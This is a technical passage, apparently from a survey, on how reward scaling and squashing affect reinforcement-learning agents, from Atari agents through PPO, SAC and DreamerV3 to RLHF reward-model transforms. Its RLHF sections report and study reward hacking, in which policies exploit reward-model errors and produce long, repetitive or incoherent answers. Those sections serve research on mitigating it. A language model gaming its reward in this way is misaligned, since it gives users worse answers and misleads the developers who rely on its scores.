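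Dann and Thangarajah also built Exponential Pong, in which the reward doubles with each point the player scores, up to a factor of about a million. Both agents failed. The squashed agent's value errors stayed around 5% while its score was low, but it never learned accurate values for positions where it had more than about seven points. They suggest that it was stuck in a loop in which its early play got worse as the large values began to dominate training, so it reached the later positions too rarely to learn their values.

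Their alternative, Spectral DQN, splits each reward across buckets with widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 3.5 of the 4 units in the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). The network predicts a separate return for each bucket. The return in points is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by its bucket's width.

Splitting rewards into buckets keeps every training signal small without changing the objective. A reward of 99 fills the first six buckets, which hold 63 points in total, and 56.25% of the seventh, which holds 64. If the agent receives this reward half the time, the average fill is 0.5 for each of the first six buckets and 0.28125 for the seventh. Multiplying by the bucket sizes gives 31.5 + 18 = 49.5 points, the correct average. The method handles random rewards correctly because it only splits and adds.

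Spectral DQN scored far higher than the other agents in Ponglantis and learned to beat the computer player comfortably in Exponential Pong. These results depended on how it balanced the errors from its buckets. When Dann and Thangarajah instead weighted each bucket's error by its width, Spectral DQN did worse than the squashed agent in both games.

In tests on six ordinary Atari games, Spectral DQN clearly beat the squashed agent in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, and lost to it in Centipede. Losing a life in Centipede triggers a stream of small rewards, which may have led the network to expect large ones too. None of the six games has a jump in rewards as extreme as the one in Ponglantis, so Dann and Thangarajah think part of the advantage comes from having smaller training targets or from learning more about minor events.

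### Averaging in the original units

Another fix keeps the squashing but averages over random outcomes in the original points. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) developed it for a logarithmic curve in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to use low discount factors, which make the value of distant rewards very small. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 0.5 one step away and about 0.001 ten steps away, so a network error that is acceptable near the reward can be far too large further away. On a logarithmic scale, each step changes the value by the same amount.

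But a logarithm compresses large values more than a square root does, which makes the bias worse. With ln(z + 1), the function used in DreamerV3's symlog predictions, averaging squashed outcomes would value the even chance of 99 points at only 9.

Logarithmic Q-learning solves this with two step sizes. It first converts its stored estimate to points and moves the converted value a small fraction of the way toward the new target. It then squashes the result and moves the stored estimate part of the way toward the squashed result. Because the first step is small, the squashing only acts on values close to the current estimate, where the curve is almost straight.

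The same repair works for h. In the gamble on 99, the unrepaired update is equivalent to using a first step size of 1 and gives 31.3 points. The updates balance at 48.4 points with a first step size of 0.1, and at about 49.4 with 0.01.

Van Seijen and colleagues measured the bias in a chain of states where 25% of moves went in the wrong direction. Without the repair, the error in the values never approached zero. They proved that the repaired method converges to the true values if the first step size shrinks to zero during training. Because a logarithm can't take negative inputs, they trained separate estimates for gains and losses, converted both to points, and subtracted the losses from the gains.

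Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to a broad class of curves and any number of reward components. They also explain that the bias can change behavior because it differs between actions and so can affect which one looks best.

Their convergence theorem requires only that the product of the two step sizes shrink to zero, which would allow the first to stay constant. But in the gamble on 99, if the first step size stays at 0.1, the updates balance at 48.4 however small the second becomes. This contradicts the theorem, so the stricter condition from 2019 appears to be necessary. The error in this example is only about 2%, and the Atari agent of van Seijen and colleagues used a constant first step size of 0.1.

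That agent, LogDQN, worked best with a discount factor of 0.96, while DQN worked best with 0.99. Dann and Thangarajah point out that in Bowling, the lower discount factor makes knocking down nine pins every time worth more than a spare, whose reward arrives later. They also note that LogDQN clips rewards, so its scores are not evidence about learning from raw rewards.

Logarithmic value estimates work poorly in games with frequent rewards, where returns are large and the logarithm is nearly flat. Fatemi and Tavakoli therefore replaced the upper part of the curve with a straight line. Across 55 games, their agent usually beat the worse of DQN and LogDQN and was often competitive with the better one.

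### How much the bias matters in Atari

An Atari game always responds the same way to the same sequence of actions, so the proof for deterministic environments nearly applies. Some randomness remains in practice because many researchers use "sticky actions", which repeat the agent's previous action with 25% probability instead of carrying out the new one. The agent also sees only recent frames, so situations that look identical to it can lead to different outcomes.

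Squashing has little effect on value estimates when returns vary only slightly. If the return from a state is about 1,000 points and varies by about 10, squashing lowers its estimated value by less than 0.02 points. The effect is much larger when a single random event decides most of the remaining return. An action that leads to 1,000 more points with probability 95% and otherwise ends the game is worth 950 points on average. An agent that squashes its value estimates values the action at 922, so it would prefer a guaranteed 925 points.

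In games without negative rewards, then, the main effect is probably some extra caution about dying. Pohlen and colleagues point out that many researchers end a training episode whenever the agent loses a life, so the agent learns that nothing of value can follow. This has a similar effect, but it treats losing one life as losing the whole game, which could easily matter more than a bias of 3%. Pohlen and colleagues did not end episodes this way.

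High Atari scores are therefore weak evidence of how squashed values would perform in a task such as a card game or a market, where chance decides large gains and losses. The error in such a task could be closer to the 37% in the gamble on 99, and averaging in the original units would matter much more.

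## Scaling returns against an exploration bonus in PPO, SAC and DreamerV3

Many agents receive an entropy bonus so that they keep trying actions whose results are still uncertain. The bonus is usually a fixed weight η times the entropy of the policy, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Multiplying every reward by the same constant changes how much randomness the agent gives up to earn reward, just as it changes the balance between reward and a KL penalty.

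Suppose the mining robot has to enter either the left tunnel, which returns 3.6, or the right one, which returns 2.71, and η = 1. The best policy gives each tunnel a probability proportional to exp(return/η), so the robot enters the left tunnel 71% of the time. If the rewards are ten times as large, it enters the left tunnel 99.99% of the time. If they are a tenth as large, this falls to 52%, so the choice is nearly random even though the left tunnel still returns more.

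Removing the bonus has its own risks. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) tested PPO on a single choice among 100 actions. Half the actions gave no reward, one gave 1 on average, and the rest gave about 0.5. In about half of the runs, PPO got stuck on the 0.5 actions because it kept raising their probability before it had ever tried the best one. An entropy bonus counters this, but only at a suitable scale. With a bonus coefficient of η = 0.1, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus picks the best action 75% of the time. If all the rewards are a tenth as large, it picks that action 2% of the time.

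### Running normalization in PPO

PPO improves a policy in small steps by limiting how much it gains from changing the probability of any action. Its standard implementation also rescales the rewards, a detail that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe as one of several that the original paper barely mentions or leaves out. When a reward r arrives, the program does four things:

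1. It updates a running total, R, to γR + r.
2. It updates an estimate of the standard deviation of R over all the experience so far.
3. It divides r by that standard deviation.
4. It clips the result, usually to between −5 and 5 or between −10 and 10.

R is a discounted sum of past rewards, used in place of the return, which is a sum of future rewards. The program doesn't subtract the mean, which avoids the problem a constant shift causes when episodes vary in length. Once the standard deviation settles, the third step divides every reward by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Only the clipping can change that ranking, and it affects only unusually large rewards.

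The division changes the balance between the reward and an entropy bonus, and the change depends on how often rewards arrive. The table shows the effect on a reward of 1 that has a fixed chance of arriving at each step, with γ = 0.99.

| Chance of the reward at each step | Standard deviation of R | Reward after division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
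| 1 in 10,000 | 0.071 | 14.1, clipped to 10 |

The same success produces a scaled reward over 20 times as large when it is very rare as when it is common. As the agent gets better at the task, each scaled reward shrinks while the bonus stays the same. The size of the raw reward has no effect, so a rare reward of 0.001 would also become 10.

Most PPO implementations then also normalize the advantages within each minibatch. This cancels the scale of the rewards in the policy update, so the bonus always competes with advantages of about 1. If the agent hasn't found any reward yet, its advantages consist only of errors in the value network, and normalization enlarges those errors to the same size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that normalization changes the exact direction of the gradient and that its statistics are noisy in small batches, but that it often helps in practice.

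### How much the normalization matters

Engstrom and colleagues tested four features of the standard PPO implementation: reward scaling, a limit on changes to the value estimates, the initialization of the network weights, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained agents with all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, choosing the best learning rate for each. Reward scaling, weight initialization and the falling learning rate each had a large effect, and the highest scores required all three.

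This result appears only in histograms. The table of scores compares agents with and without all the implementation details, for both PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the older algorithm PPO was meant to simplify. Each score in the table is an average over at least 80 agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
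| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The details raised PPO's scores by 17–20% and mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Reward scaling accounts for an unknown share of that gain. Hsu and colleagues report that scaling alone had a much larger effect, more than doubling the average reward on the same three robots. One possible reason for the difference is that Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for the agents without scaling, which can partly compensate for a bad reward scale. Hsu and colleagues also found that dividing by a well-chosen constant worked as well as dividing by the running estimate.

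Reward scaling probably helped the PPO agents in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments because the value network learns more easily from targets of moderate size. It can't have helped by improving the balance between reward and the exploration bonus, because the agents had an entropy weight of 0.

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) provide some support for this. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, varying over 50 design choices. They didn't test reward scaling, but they tested normalizing the value network's targets and converting its outputs back, much like Pop-Art without the step that preserves earlier predictions. This normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. They suspect it works by changing how fast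 the value network learns. Normalizing the advantages made little difference.

They also found little use for an entropy bonus on these robots. A soft constraint on entropy helped only on HalfCheetah, and it helped about equally at every level of entropy they required. They attribute this to a carefully chosen starting policy already exploring enough. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, a larger gain than PPO got from the implementation details combined in Engstrom and colleagues' table. But these robots receive informative rewards on nearly every step, so they are a poor test of exploration when rewards are rare.

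### Reward scale as inverse temperature in SAC

Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which is popular for controlling robots, makes entropy part of the return. At each step the agent receives

r + α × entropy,

and its value estimates include the entropy it expects in the future. PPO and DreamerV3 normally reward only the randomness of the current choice. The weight α is known as the temperature.

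SAC's entropy temperature α plays the same role as β in the KL penalty, so only the ratio of reward to temperature, r/α, matters. The original SAC fixed the temperature, so users had to find a good reward scale for each task.

A poor choice can also make the agent stall. Suppose the mining robot can again stand still at the fork, and α = 1. Each extra step at the fork offers another entropy bonus, so the best policy under SAC's objective stands still 61% of the time and takes the left tunnel only 27% of the time. With rewards ten times as large, it stands still less than 3% of the time and goes left 97% of the time. At the smaller scale, the entropy bonus acts like the constant bonus per step that kept the robot out of the tunnels entirely.

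A second version of SAC, published later in 2018, adjusts the temperature α automatically. The user sets a target for the policy's average entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. If all the rewards become ten times as large, α settles at ten times its old value and the agent behaves as before.

The drawback is that the average amount of randomness no longer depends on how much reward is at stake. When the robot can only choose between the two tunnels, an entropy target of 0.60 makes it go left 71% of the time. It would still go right 29% of the time if the nugget were worth 400. The problem is less severe in a task with many different situations, because a single α applies to all of them, so the agent can be careful where mistakes lose a lot of reward and random elsewhere.

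### How DreamerV3 predicts returns

DreamerV3 uses the same entropy weight, η = 0.0003, for every task and rescales the returns instead. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to Atari and Minecraft. Its world model learns to predict future events, including rewards. A critic estimates the value of each situation, and an actor learns a policy from short sequences that the world model generates.

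Rewards and returns in these tasks differ by many orders of magnitude, so the networks that predict them use the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

Symlog turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. Its inverse, symexp, converts back. Like MuZero's network, DreamerV3's reward and value networks output a probability for each of a fixed series of values, called bins. If a target falls between two bins, training divides it between them, with more weight on the nearer one.

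The agent turns these probabilities into a prediction differently in different versions of the paper. In the first version, 255 bins are evenly spaced from −20 to 20 in symlog units. The agent averages the bins, weighted by their probabilities, and then applies symexp. Suppose a return is equally likely to be 0 or 999. The two outcomes are 0 and 6.91 in symlog units, and their average of 3.45 converts back to about 31. Squashed value estimates have this bias when returns are random, and the logarithm makes it severe. An agent that relied on this critic would prefer a sure 50 points to this gamble, which is worth 499.5 on average.

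In the revised version, Hafner and colleagues apply symexp to the bins first, so each bin's value is in points. The agent averages these values directly and gets 499.5, which removes the aversion to risk. Training remains stable because the bins are still closer together near 0 and the size of the targets still doesn't affect the size of the updates.

Even in the first version, the bias mainly affects gambles whose outcome lies beyond the imagined sequence, which is about 15 steps long. If the world model imagines the outcome of a gamble, the critic evaluates winning and losing separately, and the actor averages the resulting returns in points.

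Hafner and colleagues found that symlog did slightly better than the square-root transform used in R2D2 and MuZero. It also did better than dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and clipping them at 10, which is close to what PPO does.

### The percentile range and its floor

To balance the returns against the entropy bonus, DreamerV3 multiplies each policy update by

(return − value) / max(1, S),

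where S is a running average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. In a game whose returns mostly lie between 0 and 5,000, S is in the thousands, and the division brings typical returns into a range of about 1. The critic continues to work in points, so only the actor's balance between return and randomness changes.

Percentiles keep a few extreme returns from setting the scale. Suppose 97 out of 100 returns are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the other three are 1,000. The full range is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 170, and the distance between the percentiles is about 9. Dividing by the full range would make the differences between ordinary returns so small that the bonus could outweigh them. The revised paper gives this as its reason for using percentiles. The first version said that large outliers would make the policy too deterministic,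 but a larger divisor shrinks the returns relative to the bonus, which makes the policy more random.

The floor of 1 matters when rewards are rare. Before the agent has found any, all its returns should be 0, but small errors in the critic make them differ slightly. Suppose these errors span a range of 0.0001. Dividing by the floor of 1 leaves them at no more than a third of η, which shifts the odds between two actions to 1.4 to 1 at most, so the agent keeps trying both. If the agent divided by 0.0001 instead, the error would become a difference of 1, more than 3,000 times η. The policy would become almost deterministic because of noise, and the agent would stop exploring before it found a reward. When the agent does find a reward of 1, the floor leaves it at 1, which is more than enough to outweigh the bonus.

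The floor therefore protects the agent by treating very small differences as noise. It makes DreamerV3 robust to rewards that are too large but not to rewards that are too small. If a designer set the reward for success to 0.0001 instead of 1, the agent would respond to a success much as it responds to the critic's errors.

Hafner and colleagues compared this design with several alternatives:

- Without the floor, performance dropped so much that they call the floor critical.
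- Normalizing the advantages, or dividing returns by their standard deviation, did worse on tasks with sparse rewards.
- Adjusting the entropy weight to keep the policy at 40% of its maximum randomness worked on many kinds of task, but explored slowly when rewards were sparse and kept the agent from top scores where speed or precision mattered. Their rule for adjusting the weight nevertheless worked better than SAC's.

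In the revised DreamerV3 paper's tests on 14 tasks, return normalization was the second most important technique for stable learning, after the world model's training objective and ahead of the binned predictions.

The final scores are impressive but don't isolate the effect of scaling. In Minecraft, where the agent receives 1 point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points and PPO 5.1. The PPO agent used running reward normalization, normalized advantages and an entropy weight of 0.01, but it had no world model. In Atari, DreamerV3 scored 250 in Bowling, well above the human score, and 408,961 in Star Gunner, where the Pop-Art agent had done worse than random play.

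### Moving the techniques to PPO

In *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether DreamerV3's techniques help an agent without a world model. They added symlog predictions, binned values, percentile scaling and two smaller changes to a well-tested PPO implementation. They trained it on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks.

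| Tasks | PPO with all the techniques, compared with ordinary PPO |
|---|---|
| Atari, clipped rewards | About the same |
| Atari, raw rewards | Much better |
| Control tasks, returns between 0 and 1,000 | Worse |

With raw rewards, the techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO gets from clipping, but clipping remained slightly better. This agrees with the earlier comparisons between clipping and Pop-Art.

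Most of the improvement came from symlog predictions, which helped dramatically when Sullivan and colleagues added them alone to PPO with raw rewards. The binned predictions seemed to hurt performance in nearly every setting. Their implementation followed the first version of DreamerV3, which averages in symlog units, so some of that harm may come from undervaluing uncertain returns. But the bins also hurt performance without symlog, where this bias is absent, and the results depended strongly on the range the bins covered.

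In Sullivan and colleagues' experiment with PPO, percentile scaling helped a little with raw rewards and hurt a little with clipped ones. It worked best together with PPO's usual normalization of advantages. If that normalization comes last, it cancels any earlier division by a constant and removes the protection that the floor provides. The experiment therefore tests learning values on a difficult scale more than balancing returns against exploration, and it is weak evidence about how useful percentile scaling is in DreamerV3.

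### Developments since 2025

*Nature* published the DreamerV3 paper in April 2025 under the title *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Later work still uses DreamerV3's percentile range, for instance in the multi-task agent of *Mixture-of-World Models*. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of each advantage, so a tiny advantage caused by an error counts as much as a large real one.

The same difficulty arises with other incentives of a fixed size. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reward each other for cooperating. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. An earlier method, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, requires a token worth at least 1 to sustain cooperation here. Multiplying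 all the payoffs by ten leaves the game strategically the same, but the token then has to be worth at least 10. Altmann and colleagues instead let the agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so the incentive grows with the payoffs and doesn't need retuning.

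## Sigmoid-transformed reward scores in language-model training

Atari games come with a score, but no program can check whether travel advice is good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to score a language model's answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise those scores. RLHF is still in use in late 2026. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a reward model's score as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

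A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. Training usually fits the Bradley–Terry model,

probability that A beats B = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 4 gives 98.2% and a lead of 8 gives 99.97%. Only differences count. Adding 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a raw score means little without another score for the same prompt to compare it with.

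### Why high scores are the least reliable

An answer that scores 4 points higher than another should lose about one in 56 comparisons with it, and an answer that scores 8 points higher should lose about one in 3,000. A dataset with one or two comparisons per answer can't distinguish these rates, so large score differences are mostly extrapolated. Yet a policy trained on the raw score gains as much reward by increasing the difference from 4 to 8 as by increasing it from 0 to 4.

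The policy can also get high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of answering well, which is called reward hacking. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training pushes the policy toward both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the policy may end up producing answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, where nothing has corrected the reward model. These answers are typically repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated.

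Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that true quality rises at first as the policy moves away from its starting point, then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. The peak's position depends on the size of the reward model, the amount of preference data and the weight of the KL penalty. A reward transform that flattens at high scores, such as a sigmoid, would reduce the incentive to go past the peak.

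### Llama 2: undoing the sigmoid

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each giving scores between 0 and 1. According to *Llama 2* (2023), training used the safety score if the prompt was likely to provoke an unsafe answer or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then applied the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid, and normalized the resulting scores by their mean and spread, a step called "whitening".

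The logit turns 0.982 back into 4 and 0.9997 back into about 8, restoring the large differences between high scores that the sigmoid had nearly erased. Meta said it whitened the scores to improve stability and balance them properly with the KL penalty. Whitening puts rewards on a common scale, so a given penalty weight β has the same strength relative to the reward whatever the reward model's original scale.

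The penalty weight β was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At β = 0.01, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies an answer's relative odds under the best policy by e^100, so the penalty would have done little to restrain a fully trained policy. But Meta trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Its researchers saw no divergence between the reward and human preferences, and suspected that repeatedly updating the models helped prevent it.

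Whitening can change the balance between the score and the KL penalty, depending on when it happens. Llama 2's training whitened the score before subtracting the penalty. *ppo norm* (2023) describes a version in TRL, a library for training language models, that whitened the rewards of individual tokens with the penalty already included. It set their standard deviation to 1 and kept their mean. This divided the score and the penalty by the same number, so the balance between them didn't change.

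However, keeping the mean also adds the same constant to every token's reward. If the rewards have mean μ and standard deviation s, whitening changes a reward r to r/s + μ(1 − 1/s). Suppose that all answers have 200 tokens and receive a score of 2 on the last one, and ignore the KL penalty. Whitening raises that score to about 14 but subtracts 0.06 from every token's reward, so an answer with 100 extra tokens loses about 6. This is another case of a constant bonus per step, but here the bonus is negative and unintentionally penalizes length.

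### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a definition of the goal. They choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. The trained model should then produce answers as if someone had sampled from the original model and kept only the good ones. The probability of an answer y would be proportional to

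ref(y) × P(good)^(1/β),

where the exponent lets the developer adjust the strength of the selection. This matches the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty if the reward is u = ln P(good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is

u = ln sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Far below the reference, this curve is almost a straight line with slope 1. Above the reference it flattens quickly and never exceeds 0.

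Wang and colleagues compare two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person might barely notice the difference, but with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10. Training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. With β = 0.1, the factors would be about ten billion for raw scores and 1.09 for transformed scores.

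The reference determines where the curve flattens. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the original model and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at many different KL weights, using a reward model with 220 million parameters. They evaluated the results with a much larger reward model and a medium-sized PaLM 2.

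Both judges rated answers from models trained on the transformed score higher than answers from models trained on the raw score, at every KL distance from the original model. The transformation also reduced two shortcuts that the raw score had encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional. Comparing policies at equal KL distance matters because any transformation that shrinks the reward also keeps the policy closer to the original model.

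Subtracting the reference score and applying the sigmoid helped only when combined. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected from the theory, because subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the best policy. Applying the sigmoid alone did worse than using the raw score. A sigmoid centered at a raw score of 0 can flatten too early for some prompts and too late for others.

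### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

sigmoid(r − r_ref),

averaged over several reference answers from the original model. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the new answer beats a reference answer.

| Lead over the reference | −8 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
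|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | −8.0003 | −4.018 | −0.693 | −0.018 | −0.0003 |
| PAR | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |

The log-sigmoid and PAR both give almost the same reward to leads of 4 and 8, but they differ for bad answers. The log-sigmoid treats −8 as much worse than −4, while PAR treats both as near-certain losses.

The choice of transform affects how the policy treats risk. Suppose one answer is certain to score 4 below the reference, while another style of answer is equally likely to score 8 below it or to match it. Under PAR, the gamble has the higher average reward, 0.25 against 0.018. Under the log-sigmoid, the certain answer does. PAR is therefore a poor choice if a terrible answer is much worse than a bad one. Above the reference, both transforms discourage risk, giving a certain lead of 4 a higher reward than an even chance of 0 or 8.

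Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is steepest at a lead of 0. The policy starts as a copy of the original model, so its early answers have leads near 0, where the steep slope lets it learn quickly. Later the policy reaches the flat part of the curve, where Fu and colleagues expect the most hacking.

### The PAR experiment

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. Their reward model agreed with the preference labels on about 70% of held-out pairs. They trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the data, using a KL weight of 0.005. They compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods.

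Three of the competing methods change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN tries to separate quality from length, and the third penalizes large scores during reward-model training. The other four transform the score. Win rates compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

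| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length, relative to the original model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.93 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1.2 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 2.1 | 1.45 |
| Running mean and spread | 0.03% | 3.5 | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 3.4 | 1.26 |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 | 4.88 |
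| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means that the policy stopped giving usable answers. When asked to help with a presentation on computer chips in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw score wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads", mixing in technical terms. ODIN, which was meant to remove the incentive for length, produced the longest answers.

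The table shows each policy at the end of training, which exaggerates PAR's advantage. The policy trained on raw scores was better earlier, and a developer who stopped training in time would have avoided its collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the quality of the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit is that the developer has more time to stop before the policy gets worse. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rates of WARM and min-max scaling declined, while PAR's stayed high.

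This is the closest thing to an independent test of the log-sigmoid, and the result is mixed. The model trained with it beat the original model on MT-Bench. It also won 53.8% of comparisons with the original before the correction for length, but did not come out ahead after the correction. One possible reason is that the log-sigmoid compares each answer with the 85th percentile, while PAR compares it with a typical answer. Because its reference is higher, the log-sigmoid flattens at higher raw scores than PAR does.

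### Why the running clip failed

The clip in this experiment limited each score to within one standard deviation of the running mean, so the limits moved as the policy's scores changed. Suppose the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the upper limit is 1. As training raises typical scores to 1, the running mean rises toward 1 too, and if the standard deviation stays the same, the upper limit approaches 2. The policy can always gain by scoring a little higher, so the clip slows the rise in scores but doesn't stop it.

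Fu and colleagues don't test this explanation directly, but another of their experiments supports it, since capping the raw score at 5 substantially reduced reward hacking.

Moving limits can't be the full explanation, though, because min-max scaling also uses running statistics and came second. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Shrinking the reward strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a range of 20 would make the KL weight of 0.005 equivalent to 0.1. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

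Min-max scaling may therefore work mainly as a stronger KL penalty. The standard deviation is usually much smaller than the range, so dividing by it strengthens the penalty less, and clipping doesn't divide the reward. This explanation fits the order of the results, but it is a guess because Fu and colleagues do not report the ranges.

PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, which shrinks every difference between scores at least fourfold. Since all the methods used the same KL weight, the experiment can't show how much of PAR's advantage comes from flattening high scores and how much from the smaller scale. A comparison at equal KL distance, like the one Wang and colleagues made, would separate the two effects.

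### Is bounding what helps?

Fu and colleagues conclude from their results that the reward should be bounded and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their tests show that bounding the reward is not enough. A sigmoid without a reference score has the same bounds as PAR but did substantially worse. So did a steeper sigmoid centered at a lead of 3 over the reference score. The policy trained with it learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later.

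The mathematics of the KL penalty leads to the same conclusion. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL weight of 0.1 still lets the relative odds of two responses shift by a factor of up to e^10. At the weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the limit is e^200, which is too large to matter in practice.

How well PAR works therefore depends on which other answers are available. For example, the original model might produce an exploit with a lead of 8 once in a million answers and a good answer with a lead of 4 once in a hundred. With β = 0.005, PAR multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good answer by only 34, because their rewards are 0.9997 and 0.982. The best policy would still give about 290 good answers for every exploit. With raw scores, the best policy would give the exploit almost every time, even at β = 0.1.

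If the prompt is so hard that the model's best honest answers have a lead of 0, the exploit's reward is 0.5 higher than theirs. At β = 0.005, the best policy then uses the exploit almost every time, even though the reward is bounded. At β = 0.1, it would use the exploit in fewer than one answer in 6,000. Flattening protects the policy only when honest answers can reach the flat part of the curve, and otherwise the KL penalty alone limits its use of the exploit.

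As the KL weight approaches zero, PAR stops protecting against reward hacking. Training then favors whichever answer scores highest, and PAR's sigmoid is an increasing function, so that answer is the same as under the raw score.

PAR also starts to flatten rather late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win rates closely matched the judge's up to about 0.8 but were unreliable above that. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4, where the sigmoid still has almost two thirds of its maximum slope. The policy can therefore gain up to another 0.2 in reward by going further into the unreliable region.

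### Other models and the smaller effect under GRPO

Bounded rewards could also help by making PPO's value network, or critic, easier to train. Fu and colleagues found that the critic's errors were smaller and steadier with PAR. They also proved that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the theorem explains little. A better argument is that moderate targets are easier to learn, which also applies to Atari agents.

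If PAR matters mainly because of the critic, it should matter less for an algorithm without one, such as GRPO, which compares each answer with others for the same prompt. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with raw scores on a second dataset, using four base models and several algorithms.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw score declines, PAR keeps improving | Raw score falls to 40%, PAR stays near 74% | Both stable |
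| Gemma2-9B | Raw score falls to 0%, PAR stable | Raw score falls to 0%, PAR avoids the collapse | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw score collapses, PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Raw score falls to 52%, PAR ends near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable | Raw score 84%, PAR 81% |

The percentages are win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Two of the researchers also rated 200 answers from PAR policies and found win rates of 70% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

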